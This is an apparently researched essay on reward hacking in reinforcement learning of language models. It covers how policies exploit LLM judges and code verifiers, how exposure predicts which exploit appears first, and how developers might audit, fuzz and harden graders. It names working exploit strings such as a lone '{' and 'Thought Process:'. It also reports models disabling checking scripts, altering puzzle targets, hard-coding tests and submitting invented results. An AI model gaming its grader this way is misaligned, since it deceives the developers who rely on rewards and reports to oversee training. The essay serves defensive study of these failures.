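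Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 iterations when it trained on the labelled model's scores, but it completed training on the unlabelled model's scores with no sign of hacking. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred iterations with the labelled model and also completed training with the unlabelled one. However, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, eventually hacked both the labelled and unlabelled models.

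Choosing among eight answers from an untrained policy is a very mild search, with a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats, so its failure to detect the difference between the two models is unsurprising. These models would make a good test for gradient attacks. Using an attack to predict correctly, before training, which model would collapse first would be much better evidence of the attack's value as a forecast than a high success rate on gibberish.

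## Which flaws does training find, and how far does its reach grow?

Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit requires measuring the policy as well as the scorer. Lyu and colleagues tried to make such predictions for LLM judges without using a gradient or any other search. Before training began, they multiplied how often the judge accepted each of 14 known exploits by how often the starting policy wrote it. The exploit with the highest product was almost always the first one the policy learned to use.

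### Exposure

The exposure of an exploit is the expected number of times per training step that the policy writes it and the judge accepts it:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Each step in these experiments sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts, or 256 responses. In one run, the starting policy answered 2.13% of problems by claiming that its "advanced algorithms" had found the answer correct, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewarded exploits per step. The same policy answered 0.59% of problems by asserting that unnamed theorems proved it right. The judge accepted this 90% of the time, but its exposure was only 1.4. As exposure predicted, training found the claim about algorithms first. This took 60 steps.

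### Thirty-six training runs

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which hardly ever writes such things unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all of them, it would reward only 0.028 exploits per step, or about eight in a run of 300 steps. In the runs where exploitation occurred, the judge first rewarded between 234 and 804 responses matching a pattern. At a constant 0.028 per step, reaching 234 would take about 8,400 steps.

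Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities artificially. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with exploits. Each exploit pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated these shares among them, so that every pattern appeared once at each share, regardless of how easily it fooled the judges.

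They then ran GRPO 36 times:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three seeded policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- 9 runs tested three more judges on hard problems.
- 3 control runs used an unseeded policy.

A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that used it successfully rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how well four measurements predicted exploitation. The last column gives the chance that a measurement ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

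| Measurement before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | Exploited ranked above unexploited, 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone does nearly as well in the last column, because many patterns fool almost no judge and are easy to rule out. It is much worse at picking the first exploit from the remaining patterns. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Low accuracy was a misleading warning sign, since the policy tended to exploit the more accurate judges.

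Exposure also predicted how soon exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps this took. In the main runs, exploitation never began for patterns with an exposure below 1.92.

### Predictions with two patterns, or with one removed

Exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than in any ordinary dataset. Six further runs used only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure would point to one pattern and one of exposure's two factors would point to the other. Each row of the table covers two runs.

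| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim about algorithms | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | 60, 50 |
| | Claim about theorems | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | never, 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | 40, 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | 50, 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim about theorems | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | 60, 50 |
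| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure won all six times. Exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, which was within the recorded margin of error.

Another four runs repeated earlier ones with a rule blocking a single pattern, to simulate a developer's patch. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Two runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the winner didn't change in either. The other two blocked the winner, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps because another pattern took its place. A developer who repairs flaws in order of false-positive rate may therefore waste the effort, and even the right repair may delay exploitation only briefly if other exploits have similar exposure.

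Exposure failed in the fourth run, where it favoured the fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the notice did little better than an average answer.

### An exploit has to beat the rest of its group

Exposure counts rewards but ignores how GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of eight responses. The average reward is q, so each accepted response is 1 − q above average and each rejected one is q below. The squared differences add up to

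8q(1−q)² + 8(1−q)q² = 8q(1−q)

Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, and dividing 1 − q by that gives the advantage of an accepted response:

A = (1−q) / √(8q(1−q)/7) = √(7(1−q)/(8q))

When q is 1/8, this gives an advantage of 2.47, as in the earlier example where the brace was the only accepted answer. If the judge also accepts four correct answers, q is 5/8 and the advantage falls to 0.72. The same exploit therefore gets 3.4 times as much reinforcement on the harder problem, where no correct answers are accepted alongside it.

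This fits what happened in training. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems. On the easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation, although that is almost five times the lowest exposure that did on hard problems. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

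The smaller reward is only part of the explanation, because rejections count too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1−q))

If a judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, this expression is 1.03 on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all responses, and training reinforces the brace. On easy problems, where it accepts about 64%, the expression is slightly negative and training discourages the brace. Training on easy problems would not discourage an exploit that the judge accepts nearly every time. Multiplying the expression by propensity gives a better score than exposure does, raising the 0.974 in the table to 0.993.

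The same formula explains why another exploit sometimes replaced the first. As the brace spread in the two runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, q approached the brace's acceptance rate of 69%, and the brace's advantage shrank towards zero. "Thought process:", with an acceptance rate of 86%, still had an advantage of (0.86 − 0.69)/√(0.69 × 0.31), or 0.37. It began to spread rapidly 10 steps after the brace in one run and 130 steps after it in the other, and had replaced the brace by step 300 in both.

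In six of the runs, a second pattern became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The first exploit was not displaced in runs where the policy had stopped producing the pattern the judge accepted more often. The false-positive rate, which query attacks measure, therefore matters more as training continues, but only for exploits the policy still produces.

### Exploits that appeared without seeding

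Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, in runs of 300 steps. The 33 seeded main runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, and all 14 patterns were already known. Seeding taught the policy the exact strings whose false-positive rates the researchers had measured. In an ordinary run, a developer has to guess which strings to measure, and the policy may find one that nobody listed. The most common exploit in the *AdvJudge-Zero* runs, for example, was an empty response.

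Two earlier studies show what a policy can find without help. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The run trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on general reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these answers. A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. The run used at most 120,000 responses, so the exploit can't have been extremely rare. Many ordinary solutions start with such a phrase, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it.

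Zhao and colleagues call strings like this "master keys" because each works on many unrelated questions. They tried ten, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in four languages. On school mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 88% of the time on average, GPT-4o 21% and Claude 4 Sonnet 5%. Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse on competition mathematics, where it accepted a blank space 58% of the time.

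These rates depend heavily on how the developer prompts the judge. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average on the school problems fell from 88% to zero. They suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question and check their own solution against the reference, ignoring the response. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the rate on these problems from 88% to 96%.

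In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest case of a better judge that was worse to train on. They fine-tuned a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to check mathematical answers. On a set of difficult cases, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

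They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each version, consulting the judge only when a rule-based checker had rejected an answer. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish. This did not happen with the original judge, and the best policy trained with it averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned judge and 55.0% for the rule-based checker alone.

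A conventional test of known exploits would have shown only a small difference between the judges. Strings of bare symbols fooled the original judge 24% of the time and the fine-tuned one 30%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues found a simpler reason by looking at individual strings. The original judge accepts "{" on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned one on 63%, but averaging over many symbols hides this gap. When they trained the same seeded policies on hard problems with each judge, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

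Which flaws training finds also depends on the policy. In the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, a half-billion-parameter policy fooled general-verifier with unfinished solutions in every run. Huang and colleagues did not see their much larger policy hack the same judge. This is probably because a larger policy leaves fewer solutions unfinished, although the rule-based checker and their answer extraction method may also have helped prevent hacking.

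### Where the first exploits come from

Fine-tuning data can unintentionally put an exploit within a model's reach. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the solution in another. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the check passed. The reward came from a program rather than a learned scorer, but the policy faced a similar choice.

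The researchers first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Two learned to cheat, and the others improved at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini had written and that had passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero and ended above 96%. Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept the rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

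The training data also influenced which exploit each model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, disabled the checking program in almost every case. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Exposure to examples would explain the difference, since the check accepts both tricks and the choice between them depends on the model's propensity to try each one.

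Llama3.1-8B never learned to cheat even after the same fine-tuning, so a few examples are not always enough. In a separate test with three smaller models and 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues found that models started cheating earlier when cheats made up a larger share of the data. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when that share was 5%, but reached roughly half when it was 10% or 20%.

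The behaviour also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's apparently successful solutions that hard-coded the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%, although the model had never done this in training. Learning one exploit may therefore make a policy more likely to write others, and an audit of the starting policy would then be out of date.

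Lyu and colleagues report that in CATCH, a 2026 test environment for programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, when a model starts hacking depends on its initial propensity to hack and on how hard it is to earn the reward honestly. The experiments with judges point to the same two factors.

### Larger runs and policies that study the grader

Sampling more responses also lets training find rarer exploits. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts at every step, or 8,192 responses per step. By step 450 their policy had written about 3.7 million responses, 48 times as many as in a full run by Lyu and colleagues. Even if Huang and colleagues' policy had written exploits as rarely as the unseeded 1.5-billion-parameter policy, it would have written about 400 by then.

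That number is within the 234 to 804 that preceded exploitation in the smaller runs, but the comparison is loose. Each update averages over its batch, so a rewarded exploit counts for less in a larger batch. A larger batch mainly makes the policy more likely to sample a rare exploit, while more steps give the exploit time to spread. On two other datasets, the same fine-tuned judge began to fail after about 400 and 200 steps, so a 300-step run would have missed the problem on two of the three datasets.

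A capable policy may find flaws by reasoning rather than by chance. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks in a sandbox where they could run commands and read files. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented results with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time constraints. Across all models, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification in the model's reasoning.

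The rate of exploits ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, had a rate of 0.6%. The two DeepSeek models' later training differs in many ways, so Thaman reports an association with reinforcement learning but does not claim that it caused the gap. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

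These tests used finished models, so they don't show what training would have reinforced. But they show that when a policy can inspect its grader, it can be very likely to use an exploit specific to that grader on its first attempt. A table of known strings wouldn't include such an exploit. The policy couldn't inspect most of the judges in the experiments above, so it could at best have guessed what they would accept.

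### Does training go beyond what the starting model can write?

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting policy. The dispute is about correct solutions, but it also matters for exploits. If training only makes responses that the starting policy already produces more common, a developer could find most future exploits by sampling that policy enough times.

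Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is mostly what happens. Like Wu and colleagues, they counted a problem as solvable if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the starting model solved 25 of the hardest school problems at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning.

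Longer training made the effect stronger. As the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions does add new abilities. The models in *Countdown-Code* picked up o4-mini's cheats in the same way.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion with 20 published models. Yang counted an improvement as new only if the starting model had finished all eight attempts at the problem and got them all wrong. These improvements, minus the problems that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

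Others have found exceptions. *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged training makes more problems solvable, although Wu and colleagues found that a later version lost more problems than it gained. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can go beyond the starting model's abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained search agent solved five questions that its starting model had missed in 64 attempts, while the reverse happened once. The starting model might have made the same searches, but the trained agent was better at using the result of one search to plan the next.

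The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that both sides may be right in different places, with new behaviour most likely on tasks just beyond what the model can already do. The disagreement is also partly about what "can already do" means. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes evidence that training mostly changes a few decisions in each response. Suppose a solution needs five unusual decisions, each with a probability of 5%. The starting model would make all five only once in 3.2 million attempts, so the solution would look new in a test with 1,024 attempts, even though the model could already make each decision. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating success in many attempts as a perfect measure of what a model could produce.

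Training could build such a sequence one decision at a time if each decision slightly raised the reward model's score, but not if a judge answered "No" until all five were in place.

An exploit like "{" is easier to find than a correct solution because it is short and because it can work for every problem. Lyu and colleagues trained on 2,229 problems in each run, so the policy had about 34 chances to find the solution to any particular problem, compared with 76,800 chances to find the brace.

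## Which attacker should a threat model assume?

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who will search for a system's flaws and what they can see and try. A flaw can be harmless under one threat model and serious under another. For example, the small policy trained against Omni-Judge never wrote the chat markers that fooled the judge, but anyone submitting text could paste them in. A developer therefore has to pick an attack that resembles the search the scorer will face.

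### A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning

The best model of this search is the policy itself. A developer can sample responses from the starting policy on the training prompts, score them exactly as training will, and look for bad responses with high scores. Lyu and colleagues measured exposure this way. In 13 of their 21 main runs with seeded policies and hard problems, at least one pattern had an exposure of 1.92 or more. Exploitation occurred in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. The threshold came from some of the same runs, but it also correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with judges that weren't used to set it.

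The sampled policy should be the one that will be trained. In the main experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero*, which used a policy with half a billion parameters, the judge wrongly accepted an average of 655 responses per run on MATH. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the same judge wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 responses in three runs. The larger policy solved more problems and exploited the judge less, and none of its runs reached the 200 wrongly accepted responses that counted as a collapse.

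A successful gradient attack gives the developer a flaw to look for in the policy's own text, but doesn't show that the policy will find it during training. A failed one is weak evidence of safety, since Qwen-PRM-7B resisted such an attack and then rewarded empty answers. Finding an exploit by sampling is much more worrying, because the policy could already produce that exploit when training starts. If sampling finds nothing, the developer learns only that exploits are probably rarer than a limit that depends on the number of samples.

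### How many samples does an audit need?

Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples from each starting policy, about 5% as many as a training run uses. If a pattern never appeared in those samples, then with 95% confidence the policy produced it less than 0.075% of the time, which means at most 0.19 rewarded exploits per training step. At that rate, a 300-step run would include about 58 rewarded exploits, far fewer than the 234 to 804 that preceded exploitation in the main runs.

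A larger run would need a larger audit. As a check on their method, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer not written in a box, and the policy began to exploit it after about 300 accepted samples. The calculation below extrapolates from that number to larger runs, which Lyu and colleagues did not do. If exploitation always takes 300 rewards, the lowest propensity that could start it is

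p = 300 / (responses in the run × false-positive rate)

The number of audit samples that gives a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p. For an exploit that the judge always accepts, this gives:

| Responses in the run | Propensity needed | Chance that 4,000 samples include the exploit | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,800 | 0.39% | >99.9% | 770 |
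| 1 million | 0.03% | 70% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.003% | 11% | 100,000 |

The audit has to grow with the run, staying at about 1% of the run's size. If the judge accepts an exploit only half the time, the exploit has to appear twice as often to collect 300 rewards, so half as many samples would reveal it.

These numbers hold only if the policy keeps writing the exploit at its starting rate, but each reward makes the policy more likely to write it again. The first patterns exploited in the main runs collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting exposure, and those in the two-pattern runs at 2.1 to 3.4 times. At 3.4 times, the largest run in the table would need an audit of 340,000 samples. Long runs also give reinforcement more time to compound. If the exploit's probability doubled every 100 steps for 1,000 steps, the run would collect about 148 times as many rewards as it would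 at a constant rate. The audit would then need about 15 million samples, more than the run itself generates.

Batch size could matter just as much in the opposite direction. Ten million responses in 1,000 steps is 10,000 per step, compared with 256 for Lyu and colleagues. If exploitation depends on the exploit's share of each batch, exploitation would take about 11,700 rewards to start, and an audit of 2,600 samples would be enough. Lyu and colleagues used only one batch size, so we can't tell from their results which assumption is closer to the truth.

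The calculation also leaves out generalisation, which can make an exploit more common before the policy has written it once.

Finally, someone has to recognise the exploit. To find patterns that nobody has listed, a developer would have to compare the judge's verdicts with a more reliable check and read the disagreements. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of 100,000 ordinary attempts, the developer would have to pick out three exploits from among about 1,000 ordinary errors.

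A pilot training run accounts for reinforcement and generalisation directly, because both happen during the pilot. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) proposes a related method, in which the developer trains the policy, updates the scorer, then resets the policy to an earlier checkpoint and trains it again. The scorer then doesn't have to resist every new attack the first time, as long as the same attack doesn't keep working. If the policy behaves very differently the second time, the first scorer may have had an exploit. However, a pilot has to run long enough for slow exploits to appear.

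### Fuzzing the grader

Software developers often test a program by feeding it large numbers of strange inputs, which they call fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies the method to verifiers, the ordinary programs that grade answers in some reinforcement learning. A verifier has no weights to attack, but it can accept wrong answers just as a learned scorer can. The procedure is simple:

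1. Write tasks with known answers.
2. Generate altered responses and record whether each is still correct. A response might give two contradictory answers, or a program might print the expected result without computing it.
3. Run every response through the verifier and through a stricter version.
4. Inspect the responses that only the original accepts.

Ray tried this on verifiers with deliberate bugs. They accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then added checks one at a time. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors. The tool-call verifier needed five further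 checks, each of which removed some errors. This helps decide which repairs to make first, although which repairs look valuable depends on the list of alterations.

Ray also tested open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number but no marked final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task requires one. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and all 40 correct responses. The tool-call checker jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test never reached the code that checks content. A report of failed attacks should therefore include how many inputs the grader could read.

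Random queries found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials in mathematics and 98 of 100 with tool calls. These figures mostly reflect how common exploits were in the pool of prepared responses. If about three-quarters of the pool were exploits, two random picks would include at least one 94% of the time.

Ray then ran a simple form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable number for each prepared response. With the buggy mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97 while only 17% of the responses were correct. With the strict verifier, the average reward was 0.91 and 91% of the responses were correct. Ray did not train a language model and acknowledges that the prepared responses don't represent what a trained policy would write. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about fuzzing, which measures what a grader accepts but not how often a policy produces it. Fuzzing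 complements an audit because it can suggest patterns that a developer would not have known to count.

### A generator trained on the reward's gradient

For this kind of training, the test should use the gradient but change the image only through the generator. The simplest test is a short training run without safeguards. A developer could also freeze the generator's weights and use the gradient to adjust the starting noise, which would show whether the generator can already make images that fool the reward model.

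If either version produces bad images with high scores, training will probably produce similar ones, because it follows the same gradient through the same generator. If the images don't get worse in a short run, that result holds only for that length of training and that set of trainable weights. The developer has to judge the images by a measure other than the reward, because the reward will go up whether or not the images get worse.

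Changing pixels directly is a less suitable test, because a successful attack may rely on a pattern that the generator can't make, as the animals with cat-like fur suggested. A failed pixel attack is better evidence than a failed attack on text, since gradients are accurate for small changes to pixels. But it doesn't prove that the reward model has no exploits. The score may be nearly flat around ordinary images, which gives the attack no direction to follow, and still be far too high for images further away.

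### An outsider who submits text to a judge

Someone who wants a high score from a deployed judge can submit any text the form accepts. Strings that don't matter in training, because a policy is unlikely to write them, therefore become a threat. If the judge's weights are public, the developer should assume that the attacker can compute gradients. But current gradient attacks on text are unreliable, so the developer should also test with searches over wording and with handwritten tricks, such as the fake template that won many comparisons on AlpacaEval.

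Keeping the weights secret helps less if a similar model is available. *AdvJudge-Zero* used beam search on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to find strings that also worked on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama. LMUnit scored rejected responses at least 4 out of 5 in 37.7% of cases without the strings and 80.9% with them. The test used only 100 cases and one target model.

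An older example comes from the board game Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The adversary could see which moves KataGo was likely to make, but not KataGo's weights. The adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo simulated 10 million moves before each turn. Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6% of games and ELF OpenGo in 4%. Even these lower rates would be quite good for an attacker who could keep trying and needed to succeed only once, though they would be of little use to someone with a single attempt.

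Filters can remove some of these exploits. When Li, Wu and Liu discarded every string with special markers, verdict words or similar artefacts, the rate at which strings from other model families fooled Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text fools that judge too.

A successful attack on a deployed judge is enough reason to repair it, since anyone with the same access could repeat the attack. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work. For example, strings taken from other models fooled general-verifier on less than 4% of questions in every dataset, but strings that imitated a prompt template fooled it on 32% of MATH questions. After Li, Wu and Liu hardened Omni-Judge, a new search using its own predictions found no exploits among 50 candidates, but new strings from two other models still fooled it on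 about 12% of questions.

### A policy that reasons about the grader

A capable policy may find an exploit by working out how the grader works, as some models did when they read the checking script in Thaman's sandbox. The best test is to give a model of similar ability the same files, tools and instructions, and ask it to get a high score without doing the task. If the policy will see the grader's prompt or source code, the test model should see them too. Random mutations and token swaps are poor substitutes, because finding an exploit may require understanding what the grader never checks.

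The Go research suggests how much an attacker can gain by understanding an exploit. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and found that it won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. Without a computer's help, Pelrine then used this strategy to beat superhuman versions of both KataGo and Leela Zero, which the adversary had beaten in only 6% of their games. A language model whose training data or prompt describes exploits of LLM judges might similarly adapt them to a judge that nobody has attacked before, although Go is only a loose analogy.

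If a model asked to cheat finds an exploit, the test shows that a model can reach the exploit by reasoning, but not that the policy will use it. A model asked to cheat may do so far more often than one asked to solve the task, so the developer also has to run the ordinary task to estimate how often the policy will cheat. If the model finds no exploit, the result is reassuring only for models about as capable as the one tested. The policy also gets thousands of attempts with feedback during training, and it may end up more capable than the model that tested the grader.

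Failed tests are weak evidence here, so it makes sense to limit what the policy can learn about the grader. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* recommends that a system in training should be able to query only the helper models needed for its reward. It also recommends several independent checks of different kinds, so that one may still detect an exploit if the others fail. Averaging similar graders is less useful, since an exploit for one often works on another and a policy could combine exploits for several.

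### Would fresh human labels fix the flaws in time?

All of these tests treat the scorer as fixed. In some training, though, developers keep updating the reward model with new human labels of the policy's latest responses. FAR AI's post argued that a model in training will exploit the weaknesses of any model that supervises it. In the comments under the post in 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave disagreed about how much these updates help.

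Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does not need a robust reward model. If the policy finds an exploit, people will see the bad responses and mark them down, and the next version of the reward model will stop rewarding them. Until the next labels arrive, the reward model only has to be right on average about what the current policy writes. Training with a less robust reward model therefore requires more human labels, though Greenblatt expected larger models to need fewer.

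Gleave, of FAR AI, accepted much of this but thought it could take an enormous number of labels. If each label fixes a whole class of exploits, the number needed may grow roughly in proportion to the difficulty of the task. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, it could grow exponentially. Gleave agreed that the reward model has to be robust only in the region the policy is likely to explore, but thought that current models weren't robust enough even there. The problem would be worse for policies meant to outperform people, because training them would take many more steps than people could supply labels for.

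Later experiments support Greenblatt's view that corrections can generalise well. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, about 1,000 examples were enough to stop the attack. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, hardening a judge nearly eliminated rewards for empty answers, even though the paper's search had never found that exploit.

But the choice of examples matters a lot. Before any hardening, strings from other model families fooled Omni-Judge on 30% of questions. After Li, Wu and Liu hardened it with ten strings chosen to cover nine kinds of exploit, the figure was 4%. With 50 strings, most of them from just two kinds, it was 99.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, and a second judge showed no such effect. Still, a policy that has converged on one exploit would produce this kind of lopsided data, so fresh labels might not always help as much as Greenblatt expected.

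Gleave's claim about the region near the policy has held up well. The policy that answered with only "Thought Process:" had taken its exploit from the opening of ordinary solutions. New exploits can also appear quickly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit, they delayed the next one by only 2,560 to 5,120 responses, so people would have had to find and correct each exploit at about that pace. However, these experiments used fixed judges and collected no new human labels, so they don't test whether Greenblatt's process would work.

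The two also disagreed about how much harm a hacked reward model does. Greenblatt expected it mainly to make the product less useful, which companies would notice early and have a strong incentive to fix. Gleave worried that even a temporary error could train part of the model to work against its developers, and that later corrections might teach it to hide this better. In a later discussion under the Go post, Gleave mostly agreed that with ordinary human feedback, the problem is sample efficiency and the worst outcome is probably a useless model. Gleave thought this argument fails when responses are too complex for people to judge, because people then can't provide reliable corrections.

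Most of the exploits in the experiments on judges fit Greenblatt's description. For example, anyone reading the output would notice a policy that answers every problem with "{". The policy trained on Skywork-1.5B is closer to what worried Gleave, because a person without the answer key would need much longer to reject its elaborate wrong solutions.
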